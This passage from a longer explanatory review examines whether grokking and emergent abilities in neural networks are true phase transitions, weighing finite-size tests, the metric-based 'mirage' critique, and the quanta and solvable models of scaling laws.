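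In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues showed that networks learn this task gradually, not by lucky guessing. The training signal slightly favours the secret positions, so the network makes steady progress while its accuracy stays flat. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits them with introducing the idea of a progress measure.

A well-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads. These are a type of attention head, the component of a transformer that uses information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the next token will be the one that followed it before. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form during a short stretch of training in models with two or more layers,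 and they called this a phase change. The circuit needs one head to label each token with the token before it and another to search those labels. Neither is much use for this purpose without the other, which may be why the ability appears quickly.

A simpler solution can also delay the final one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes transformers trained on random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They begin by giving every symbol the same probability, then learn how common each symbol is. This second stage can delay the final one, in which they learn to count which symbol follows which.

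Induction heads form in models of many sizes, but a finite-size test would also have to show that the change narrows as the models grow.

### Training time and training fraction

An abrupt change can appear in two different curves. One plots a single network's accuracy against training time. The other plots the final state of networks against a control parameter, such as the fraction of the table used for training. Physicists define phase transitions by the second curve. The boiling point of water, for example, does not depend on how quickly a kettle heats it.

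Performance can change abruptly with training time without changing abruptly with the amount of data, and the reverse is also possible. In the permutation experiment, generalisation came late in training, but accuracy eventually reached 100% over a range of training fractions. In the perceptron with binary weights, the best solution changes suddenly at about 1.25 examples per weight, however quickly or slowly a training procedure finds it.

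A steep rise in the time to generalise as the training fraction falls is easy to confuse with a true transition in the final state, because every experiment stops at some point. All networks below some training fraction will not have generalised by then, so a plot of final accuracy will show a threshold. At the rate that Power and colleagues measured, ten times more training would lower this threshold by about six percentage points. If the transition were in the final state, the threshold would stop moving once training was long enough.

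### Five explanations of the delay

Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel (2024) argued that grokking in a class of two-layer networks is a first-order transition. In Zhao's general version of this picture, the network's free energy has one minimum for memorising and another for generalising. Their depths change smoothly, but the favoured state switches when the generalising minimum becomes the deeper one. A network can stay stuck in the memorising minimum after that point, much as the binary perceptron can at a poor solution, which would explain the delay in generalising. Near the transition, otherwise identical training runs should fall into two groups.

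Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay favours whichever circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the general rule needs the same weights for any number of examples. Above some critical number of examples, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does. If this is right, a network that has already generalised should lose the ability when it continues training on a much smaller data set ("ungrokking"), and near the critical number the delayed rise in test accuracy should stop partway ("semi-grokking"). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues predicted both effects and then confirmed them. This is strong support, because an account invented only to fit the original delay would not be expected to predict either effect.

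Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, look instead at the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the training loss is typically shaped like an L and the test loss like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data while its test loss is still high, and it generalises only after its weights have shrunk. Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of each weight per step, so by itself it needs a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay) to shrink the weights by a given factor. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. However, the explanation doesn't fully account for the best-known run of Power and colleagues, which had no weight decay to shrink the weights.

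Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe grokking as a change from "lazy" to "rich" learning. In the lazy stage, the network's features barely change, and it fits the training data by combining the features it started with, which are usually a poor basis for generalising. Later the features change to suit the task. This account does not require the shift from lazy to rich learning to become infinitely sharp in a large network.

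Zhang and colleagues (2025) liken grokking to the behaviour of glass. A liquid that cools too fast can solidify in a disordered arrangement and then relax very slowly towards a better one. In this analogy, memorising corresponds to the rapid cooling and generalising to the slow relaxation. The temperature at which a liquid appears to turn into glass depends on how fast it cools, so on this view the apparent threshold for grokking should depend on how long training lasts.

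These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Varma and colleagues mainly explain which solution the network ends up with, while the weight-size, lazy-to-rich and glass accounts mainly explain why it takes so long to get there. A network could have a sharp threshold in the number of examples and still approach its final state slowly.

The delay itself is weak evidence for physics specific to neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fits smooth curves without a neural network.

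### A finite-size test

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of curve directly in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They used the modulus p as the system size, so in a larger system the same transformer has to learn a larger arithmetic table. The control parameter is f, the fraction of the table used for training.

Their order parameter comes from the network's internal representation of unseen examples. They recorded the values in its last hidden layer, found the independent directions in which these values vary, and calculated

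m = ln(variance in the top five directions / variance in all the others).

m is 0 if the top five directions account for half the variance, and 2.2 if they account for 90%. The rotation algorithm organises the representation around a few directions, so m should be large in networks that have learned it.

The first set of experiments on addition covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. Bi and colleagues trained 50 networks with different random seeds for each combination, or 6,500 runs in total. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps, and they averaged m over the last part of it, so the result describes the final state rather than the path to it. As p grew, the change from low to high m became steeper, and its position settled near the same training fraction.

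Steepening is necessary for a phase transition but not sufficient, so they also used a method that the physicist Kurt Binder developed for magnets in 1981. It relies on the quantity

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over many measurements. In a hot magnet, the alignment m fluctuates around zero in a bell curve, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and U = 0. In a cold magnet, m is always close to one of two opposite values. Then ⟨m⁴⟩ = ⟨m²⟩², and U = 2/3. The larger the magnet, the closer U is to 0 on the hot side and to 2/3 on the cold side. At the critical temperature, the fluctuations have the same shape in large magnets of every size, so the curves for different sizes all cross at that temperature. A crossover has no such temperature, and its curves have no lasting common crossing.

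For the networks, the average is over the 50 runs. Their m does not vary symmetrically around zero, so the values 0 and 2/3 no longer have their usual meaning, but a common crossing would still be evidence of a transition. The crossings clustered near f = 0.39, with no significant drift as p increased.

Bi and colleagues then repeated the test close to the crossing, with six primes from 149 to 397, 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, and again 50 runs each. The crossings were near 0.418, and their spread narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

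Another test uses the differences between runs with the same p and f, which are largest near the threshold. The peak in these differences should keep growing with system size at a continuous transition but level off in a crossover. Bi and colleagues fitted the peak's height with a power law in p and with the levelling curve a(1 − e^(−bp)), then compared the two fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC measures how closely a curve fits, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on the fit.

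The power law's AIC was lower than the levelling curve's by 11.4 in the first set of experiments and by 16.8 in the second. A difference of more than 10 is usually considered strong evidence for the model with the lower AIC. If each prime contributes one peak, the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first set and about 16 times in the second. The second comparison rests on only six points, so it is less conclusive than it looks.

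### Continuous or first-order?

Even if this is a transition, its type is unresolved. Bi and colleagues took the lowest value that U reaches for each prime and extrapolated it to infinite p. The first set of experiments gave 0.001 ± 0.157, which they read as leaning towards a continuous transition. In the second set, the two largest primes had negative minima, and the extrapolated value was −0.67 ± 0.11. A strongly negative minimum is typical of a first-order transition. U would be −0.67 if, for example, a fifth of the runs had a high m and the rest were near zero.

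In that case the runs should form two groups, as they would in Rubin and colleagues' account. Bi and colleagues looked for two groups at every setting close to the threshold but found only one group, so they leave the type of transition open.

### How far the result can be trusted

Bi and colleagues say that they would have had to reject the claim if the curves had not steepened, the crossings had drifted, the peaks had levelled off, or the closer measurements had removed the common crossing. Few uses of the term "phase transition" in machine learning have been tested this way.

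The range of sizes is narrow, however, with the largest prime only 7.5 times the smallest. In a true phase transition, the steep region should narrow as p^(−1/ν), where p is the prime and ν is a critical exponent. Estimates of 1/ν from these data run from 0.5 to 3.0, so the predicted narrowing from the smallest prime to the largest is anywhere from 2.7-fold to about 420-fold. Bi and colleagues consider the exponents too unstable to assign grokking to a universality class.

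The location of the threshold is also less certain than the spread of 0.019 suggests. The two sets of experiments gave 0.390 and 0.418, and an earlier analysis of the first set gave 0.411 for addition, 0.431 for multiplication and 0.465 for subtraction. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, so a network that sees only symbols should need almost the same fraction for both. The gap of 0.02 between addition and multiplication probably comes more from error in the method than from any difference between the operations.

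Some choices in the analysis may have favoured the conclusion that there is a phase transition. Bi and colleagues take the crossings from what they call the dominant branch, a selected cluster that leaves out stray crossings. All 50 runs at each setting use the same division of the table into training and test examples, so the results don't show how much a different division would matter. The levelling curve is also a weak alternative to the power law, because it can never rise faster than in proportion to p. The comparison would therefore favour a power law even for a crossover whose peak rose faster than that at first and levelled off later.

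The fixed training length may matter most. Each step uses 512 examples. At f = 0.4 and p = 53, the training set has about 1,100 examples, and 40,000 steps go through it about 18,000 times. At p = 397 it has about 63,000 examples, and the same steps go through it only about 325 times. Larger systems therefore get far less training per example, and some of their runs may not have finished. Repeating the measurements near the threshold with ten times as many steps would show whether the threshold moves, as the comparison with glass implies.

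### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, varied the weight decay instead of the training fraction. Below about 0.016, almost no networks generalised in the time allowed, and at 0.1 nearly all did. Between 0.1 and 2.0, the time to generalise fell from 1,090 epochs (passes through the training set) to 83, but at 10 the networks collapsed. Of the three model sizes, which ranged from 0.82 million to 85 million parameters, the two smaller had about the same threshold. In three other architectures, the threshold ranged from 0.014 to 0.051.

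Different thresholds are compatible with a shared transition, since details such as architecture can shift a critical point. But this threshold may only reflect how long training lasted. If the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay, doubling the training time should halve the weight decay needed to generalise before training ends. Verma discusses this possibility and reports an exponent of 0.757 for the time to generalise, but does not claim a universality class. Longer runs also make it less clear what counts as the final state, since four of 20 networks trained for 20,000 epochs lost the ability they had gained.

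Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, trained networks of 81 to 2,001 parameters on XOR, a task in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is yes. XOR has only four possible input pairs, and Wang trained and tested on all of them, so this experiment contains no delayed generalisation. Wang fed the gradients (the changes that training makes to the weights) into a model from earthquake research, in which large values spill over to their neighbours and set off avalanches. The largest avalanche grew with the number of parameters N as N^0.90 before the jump in accuracy and as N^1.20 after it, while random gradients gave N^0.99.

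So the gradients of different weights do become related in a new way. But these exponents describe how avalanches grow with network size and don't show that the change in accuracy sharpens. In a companion study, Wang reports the same pattern for modular addition, using a proper test set.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training time in place of temperature in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*. They trained 30 networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97 and applied the renormalization group. Neurons have no positions, so Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair interacts, arranged the neurons in a line with strongly interacting ones close together, and merged neighbours in pairs. The critical exponents they derived were within 1% to 10% of those estimated directly from the training runs.

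That agreement is hard to interpret. All the networks were the same size, so the experiment could not test whether the change sharpens as networks get larger. The constructed line gives only a weak notion of distance, because the closest 2.5% of pairs interact just 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant 2.5%. The order parameter, the total squared size of the weights, is also clearly non-zero on both sides of the change. Its fluctuations peak at epoch 118, but test accuracy rises fastest at epoch 145, which Chen and colleagues took as the critical point.

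Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. Around epochs 230 to 250, several statistics of its output changed together. The average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and its correct words became more evenly spaced. The pattern appeared in all five runs, although the ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is reasonable evidence that the model began to form whole words during a short period. However, the study can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, because it used only one model size and had no control parameter except time.

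| | What was varied | Sizes compared | Tests delayed generalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Training fraction | p from 53 to 397 | Yes |
| Verma | Weight decay | 0.82 to 85 million parameters | Yes |
| Wang | Training time | 81 to 2,001 parameters | Not with XOR |
| Chen and colleagues | Training time and weight decay | One | Yes |
| Hong and Hong | Training time | One | No |

Of these, only Bi and colleagues measured the final state against a control parameter at many sizes and checked whether the change sharpened.

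### What would the infinite system be?

A magnet has an obvious large-size limit because adding more of the same atoms changes nothing else, but grokking has no equally natural one. An experimenter could enlarge the table, the network's width or depth, or the amount of training, and each choice leads to a different limit.

Bi and colleagues varied the table rather than the network because changing the network would mean comparing different models. They acknowledge that a large enough p would exceed what a network with a fixed width of 128 can hold, and they do not claim to have established an infinite limit for networks in general.

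The problem is serious for grokking because the network has to memorise before it generalises. At p = 10,000 and f = 0.4, the training set would contain 40 million answers of about 13 bits each, or some 530 million bits. The network would have about 3 million parameters, most of them in the tables for its input and output symbols. It would need to store roughly 180 bits in each parameter, but a computer typically uses at most 32. The network therefore could not memorise the training set, so there would be no delayed generalisation in the infinite limit of this series of experiments.

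Enlarging the network alone has a different drawback, because in one standard limit of infinite width the internal features do not change during training and the network never leaves the lazy stage. Other ways of scaling the starting weights and learning rates let the features change, and the choice of scaling can determine whether grokking occurs.

Finite-size tests can still be useful. Physicists also infer transitions from small simulated systems, but they know in advance how to scale those systems up. For grokking, researchers could enlarge the network together with the table, so that the network can always memorise the training examples, and lengthen the training to match. They would need to choose this scaling rule before seeing the results, because a different rule might move the threshold or remove it.

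## Do abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly?

On some tests, small language models do no better than guessing and much larger ones do well, even though the loss falls smoothly as models grow. Part of this contrast comes from how researchers score the tests. However, some curves of test score against model size still bend when the scoring changes, and a smooth loss can be the sum of many small, abrupt steps. The same models can therefore show both smooth aggregate laws and sudden changes, as physics would lead us to expect.

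### How "emergent" came to mean sudden

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They traced the idea to Anderson's "More Is Different". By this definition, an emergent ability could appear gradually or suddenly. But they added that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also wrote that performance typically stays near chance up to a critical scale and is well above chance beyond it, and they called this a phase transition. "Emergent" therefore came to mean unpredictable and sudden as well as new.

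Their main evidence was eight plots covering five families of models. Every test question was preceded by a few worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored about as well as random guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

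On a test called Word in Context, results from smaller models were misleading. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed it at every size, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with 540 billion parameters, without either of the changes they had suggested.

The critical scale also varied between model families. Chinchilla did well on MMLU with 70 billion parameters, whereas Gopher did so only with 280 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore warned against treating any particular size as a property of the ability.

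Each point on these plots is a separate model, and the models are far apart in size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites results in which GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. The last two sizes differ by a factor of 13, so we can't tell from the plot whether accuracy jumps or climbs steadily between them.

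Four of the eight plots used tasks from BIG-bench, a benchmark that Srivastava and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Beyond the Imitation Game*. More than 400 researchers at 132 institutions contributed its 207 tasks. The tasks on which models improved gradually usually relied on knowledge or memorisation, while those with a "breakthrough" at some critical scale often involved several steps, or a brittle metric that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The suspicion that scoring creates some of the jumps therefore dates back to the paper that introduced BIG-bench, the main collection of examples.

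### One wrong token spoils the answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a testable argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the model scores a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

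| Probability that one token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the second, the model eliminates three of its five errors, but its score rises only from almost zero to 11%. From the second row to the last, it eliminates fewer than two more errors, and its score rises to 90%. The first model would probably score zero on a 100-question test, even though it gets half its tokens right.

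In general, if the loss per token falls with the number of parameters N as (c/N)^b, the probability of getting all m tokens right is

exp( −m · (c/N)^b ).

On a logarithmic size axis, the formula has the same shape for every answer length m, although Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that longer answers make the curve look sharper. A longer answer only moves the curve towards larger models, so more of the measured sizes fall in the flat part. Physicists would call this a crossover, because the steep region never narrows.

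The score also rises slowly if b is small. For it to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss has to fall 22-fold. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 for text, that takes nearly 9,000 times as many parameters.

If all the additions are equally hard, the loss on a whole answer is minus the logarithm of the accuracy, or about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 for the three GPT-3 models. These values lie close to a power law with an exponent of 0.8 to 0.9, so Schaeffer and colleagues are right that one smooth curve can account for the apparent jump. But the loss on arithmetic fell much more steeply than the average loss on text, and the choice of metric does not explain why.

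### The tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped abruptly as the models grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and performance improved gradually with model size. By generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

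They then analysed published BIG-bench results. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence, and more than 92% of the abilities that Jason Wei had labelled emergent were measured with one of two metrics. These were exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple choice grade, which gives a point only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use these two metrics, because common metrics would account for many of the cases even if scoring made no difference.

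When Schaeffer and colleagues scored Google's LaMDA models on the same tasks with the Brier score instead of multiple choice grade, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In one family of networks, which compressed and reconstructed small photographs, the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off, an ability seemed to appear at a particular size. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by requiring a network to classify several in a row correctly. This proves that a metric can produce a jump on its own, but not that it did so in every published case.

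They also raised a statistical worry. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few sharp curves should turn up by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

They concluded, more modestly than their title suggests, that language models might still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appeared to be mirages. They could not query several of the models involved, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also acknowledged that errors on successive tokens are not independent. Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

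### Jumps that a new metric does not remove

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They accepted that the scores failed to show this progress, but considered the explanation incomplete, because many jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and because the explanation didn't let them predict where a score would start to rise.

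In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 data sets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. This helps explain why Chinchilla needed fewer parameters than Gopher, since it trained on more data and reached a lower loss.

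On eight data sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Question format does not explain the difference, because RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, was among the eight.

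Du and colleagues responded to Schaeffer and colleagues by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability assigned to the right option and the Brier score. The bend remained with both. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

A model's Brier score can improve even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. A model that always gives the first of four options 70% and the others 10% each has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it instead gives every option 25%, the score improves to 0.75. A smooth improvement in the Brier score therefore doesn't prove gradual learning, which weakens the LaMDA test.

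The four tasks that share the threshold are two pairs of similar tasks, which makes their agreement less impressive. The mathematics problems are still open to the original objection, because they require an exactly right final answer and Du and colleagues did not rescore them. The value of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

The curve has a bend rather than a jump, like the order parameter at a continuous transition. But the three model sizes followed the same curve, so there is no sign that the bend sharpens as the models get larger, which a true transition would require.

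Another reply accepts the arithmetic of the metric objection but denies that all-or-nothing scoring distorts the results. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not reach the right person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For such tasks, the score that jumps is the one users care about. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this reply when they say that the best metric depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds.

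The same multiplication can happen inside a task. Maya Okawa and colleagues (2023) found that an ability that combines several skills can appear abruptly even though each skill improves smoothly, because its success rate depends on the product of the skills' success rates. If three skills each work 50% of the time, the combination works 12.5% of the time, rising to 73% when each skill reaches 90%.

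### Is a steep curve enough?

Krakauer and colleagues argue that the dispute is about the wrong property. In the science of complex systems, they say, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a much shorter description can predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without tracking individual molecules. Such a description may become available gradually, so emergence does not have to be abrupt. They complain that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), treat emergence as the discontinuous appearance of an ability.

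By the same reasoning, an abrupt change isn't necessarily emergence. A program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the final loop, but nobody would call the finished program emergent. Krakauer and colleagues think that training is more like programming than like cooling a magnet. A magnet's atoms are nearly identical and follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts every weight individually to fit a vast amount of human knowledge. A network may therefore have simply absorbed an ability from its training text.

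They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions. An experimenter cools a magnet by changing one number, its temperature, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interacting parameters with a large and varied body of text. It is also not clear that the models have distinct phases. The results of Du and colleagues partly address these doubts, since the loss is a single number that predicted the scores of models of several sizes, but they don't show that distinct phases exist.

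Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from inside the network, such as a compressed internal model that the network uses, or a new set of basic features from which it builds its representations. They discuss a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to have formed an internal model of the board. They consider this evidence incomplete, because another study described the model as a large bag of heuristics, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

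This is a reasonable standard for the word, and researchers can sometimes meet it. The rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in networks trained on modular addition is a short description that explains a network with many thousands of weights. The algorithm also formed gradually, which supports the claim that whether a network reorganises is a separate question from whether it does so suddenly. But the standard is loose, because Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions (scaling, criticality, compression, new bases and generalisation) and require at least one. The critique also doesn't help anyone estimate how large a model must be to pass an exam.

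### A smooth sum of steps

Unlike the metric objection, which attributes apparent jumps to the way smooth progress is scored, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that progress is sudden and shows how the loss can still fall smoothly. It supposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, called quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

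Let the quantum at rank k be the one needed for a fraction p_k of all predictions, and assume that these fractions follow a power law:

p_k = k^(−(a+1)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of k^(−(a+1)) over all ranks, so that the fractions add up to 1. (This a is one less than the a of Zou and colleagues, whose similar theory came later.) Suppose also that each prediction needs one quantum, and that a missing quantum adds the same amount d to the loss whenever a prediction needs it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an excess loss of d times the combined frequency of all the others. For large n, an integral is a good approximation to that sum:

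loss above the floor = d · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (d/Z) ∫ k^(−(a+1)) dk = (d/(aZ)) · n^(−a),

with the integral running from n to infinity. The loss above the floor therefore falls as a power law with exponent a, even though each quantum arrives all at once.

With a = 0.5 and d = 1, for example, the sum Z is 2.61 and the loss falls as follows.

| Quanta learned | Loss above the floor | Share of it removed by the next quantum |
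|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.005% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta learned cuts the loss about 3.2-fold, so the points lie almost on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Learning the 500th quantum has no visible effect on that line, but it takes a model from failing to passing a test that needs only that quantum.

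If a task needs several quanta, performance improves gradually when they are far apart in rank and shows a breakthrough when they are close together. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this explains why BIG-bench contains tasks of both kinds.

### A relation that the model gets wrong

To relate n to the number of parameters N, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum uses the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is a. For data, they assume that a quantum has to be useful in a fixed number of training examples before the model learns it. The exponent for data is then a/(a+1), by the same counting argument as in Zou's theory.

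Both exponents depend on a alone, so measurements can contradict the model. The model implies that the loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies 0.071 for data, but his team measured 0.095. The corrected Chinchilla fit has 0.35 for parameters, which implies 0.26 for data, but its data exponent is 0.37. Only Hoffmann's original fit, which was faulty, comes close, with a predicted 0.25 and a measured 0.28. Zou's theory can match all these pairs, but only because it has a second adjustable number.

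*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for training time, where the quanta model usually predicts too small an exponent. It proposes the Domino model instead, in which the exponents for parameters and time are equal. By its account, this fits published scaling laws better. Both models fail when use falls exactly as 1/k, because a is then zero and the loss would not fall.

### Does knowledge come in pieces?

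Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with the required structure. They combined 500 versions of the parity task, each with its own three secret positions among 100 bits, and added a signal indicating which version to solve. Some versions were much more common than others, with a = 0.4. Small networks learned each version abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and training time. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure.

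For language, Michaud and colleagues recorded the Pythia models' loss on each of about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, while on most it improved at several sizes. They borrow terms from genetics and call the first kind of token monogenic, because it would depend on a single quantum, and the second kind polygenic. But enough small steps can add up to any smooth curve, so a gradual curve is not evidence against quanta. Since the theory can explain both kinds of curve, neither gives it much support.

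The abrupt curves are not conclusive either, because there was only one training run at each size and an apparent step could be due to chance. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

They also looked for the quanta directly. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, training on either token should push the weights in similar directions. Using the smallest Pythia model, they sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 groups by the similarity of these directions. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers.

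Next, they ranked the groups by size. Without the largest model, which did not fit the trend, Pythia's loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of 1.083. The measured slope was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and Michaud and colleagues describe the two values as very roughly compatible.

That is a weak test, because the predicted loss exponent is the slope minus 1. A slope between 1.04 and 1.44 allows any loss exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, which includes almost every value reported for language models. The grouped tokens were also all ones the smallest model already predicted well, but the shape of the loss curve depends on the quanta that models have yet to learn.

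*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming one, which supports part of the quanta hypothesis. But its model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than one at a time.

### A model with an exact solution

The quanta model does not say how a network learns a skill, only that it does so all at once. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replace this assumption with a calculation. In their model, the strength R of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, loosely corresponding to the two layers of a small network. During training, each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. Progress is therefore very slow while both are small, speeds up as they reinforce each other, and slows again as the skill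 nears its full strength S. The solution is

R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) · exp(−2ηpST)),

where R₀ is the starting strength, η the learning rate, p the frequency of the skill and T the training time.

With time measured in units of 1/(2ηpS), a skill that starts at a thousandth of its full strength reaches 10% after 4.7 units and 90% after 9.1. One that starts at a millionth reaches 10% after 11.6 units and 90% after 16.0. The rise takes 4.4 units in both cases, so it looks more abrupt after a longer wait, but it is still a smooth crossover with no critical point. Rare skills have a smaller p, which makes the unit of time longer, so they start later and rise more slowly. Adding up the losses on all the skills gives the same exponents that Michaud and colleagues had derived for parameters, data and time.

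Nam and colleagues tried to predict when a small real network would learn five parity skills with a = 0.6. Their model has the skills built in, whereas a network must discover them, so they added an adjustable constant for each resource (training time, data and network size) and set it using a network that learned a single skill. That network needed about 800 examples of the skill and about four hidden neurons, and it learned 22 times more slowly than the original formula predicts. With these constants fixed, the model predicted fairly well how the strength of all five skills would grow with each resource. For example, it implies that the network needs about 1,350 examples in total to learn the most common skill and about 17,700 to learn the least common.

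Skills took longer to reach full strength than predicted, because different neurons learned at different speeds. As the amount of data grew, the change was more abrupt than predicted. Networks with few neurons sometimes learned a rare skill in place of a common one, which made the results for network size noisy. In a transformer trained on the same kind of task, the five skills appeared at times that scaled as the predicted power of their rank.

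This comes closer to an advance prediction than most of the evidence on emergence, since Nam and colleagues fixed the constants on one system and applied them to another. However, a simpler rule would give much of the same prediction from the skill frequencies alone. If the amount of training needed is inversely proportional to how often a skill occurs, the fifth skill should take 13 times as long as the first. The exact solution mainly adds the shape of each rise. Both methods also rely on a list of independent skills with known frequencies, which nobody has for text.

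Researchers could still test for discrete skills in language without a full list of them. They could train many models at closely spaced sizes, with several random starting weights at each size, and measure the loss on tokens that seem to depend on one skill. The individual losses would be more informative than their average, which might hide a real step if the size needed to learn the skill varies with the starting weights. If the skill is discrete, models near the threshold should fall into two groups, those that have learned it and those that have not. If learning is gradual, most of them should have similar, intermediate losses.

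## Have scaling laws improved forecasts of what models can do?

Developers can now predict a large model's loss, and sometimes its score on a particular test, before they train it. They are much less able to predict what the model will be useful for, because that requires going from compute to loss, from loss to test scores, and from test scores to useful work, and the relationships become less regular with each step.

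### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

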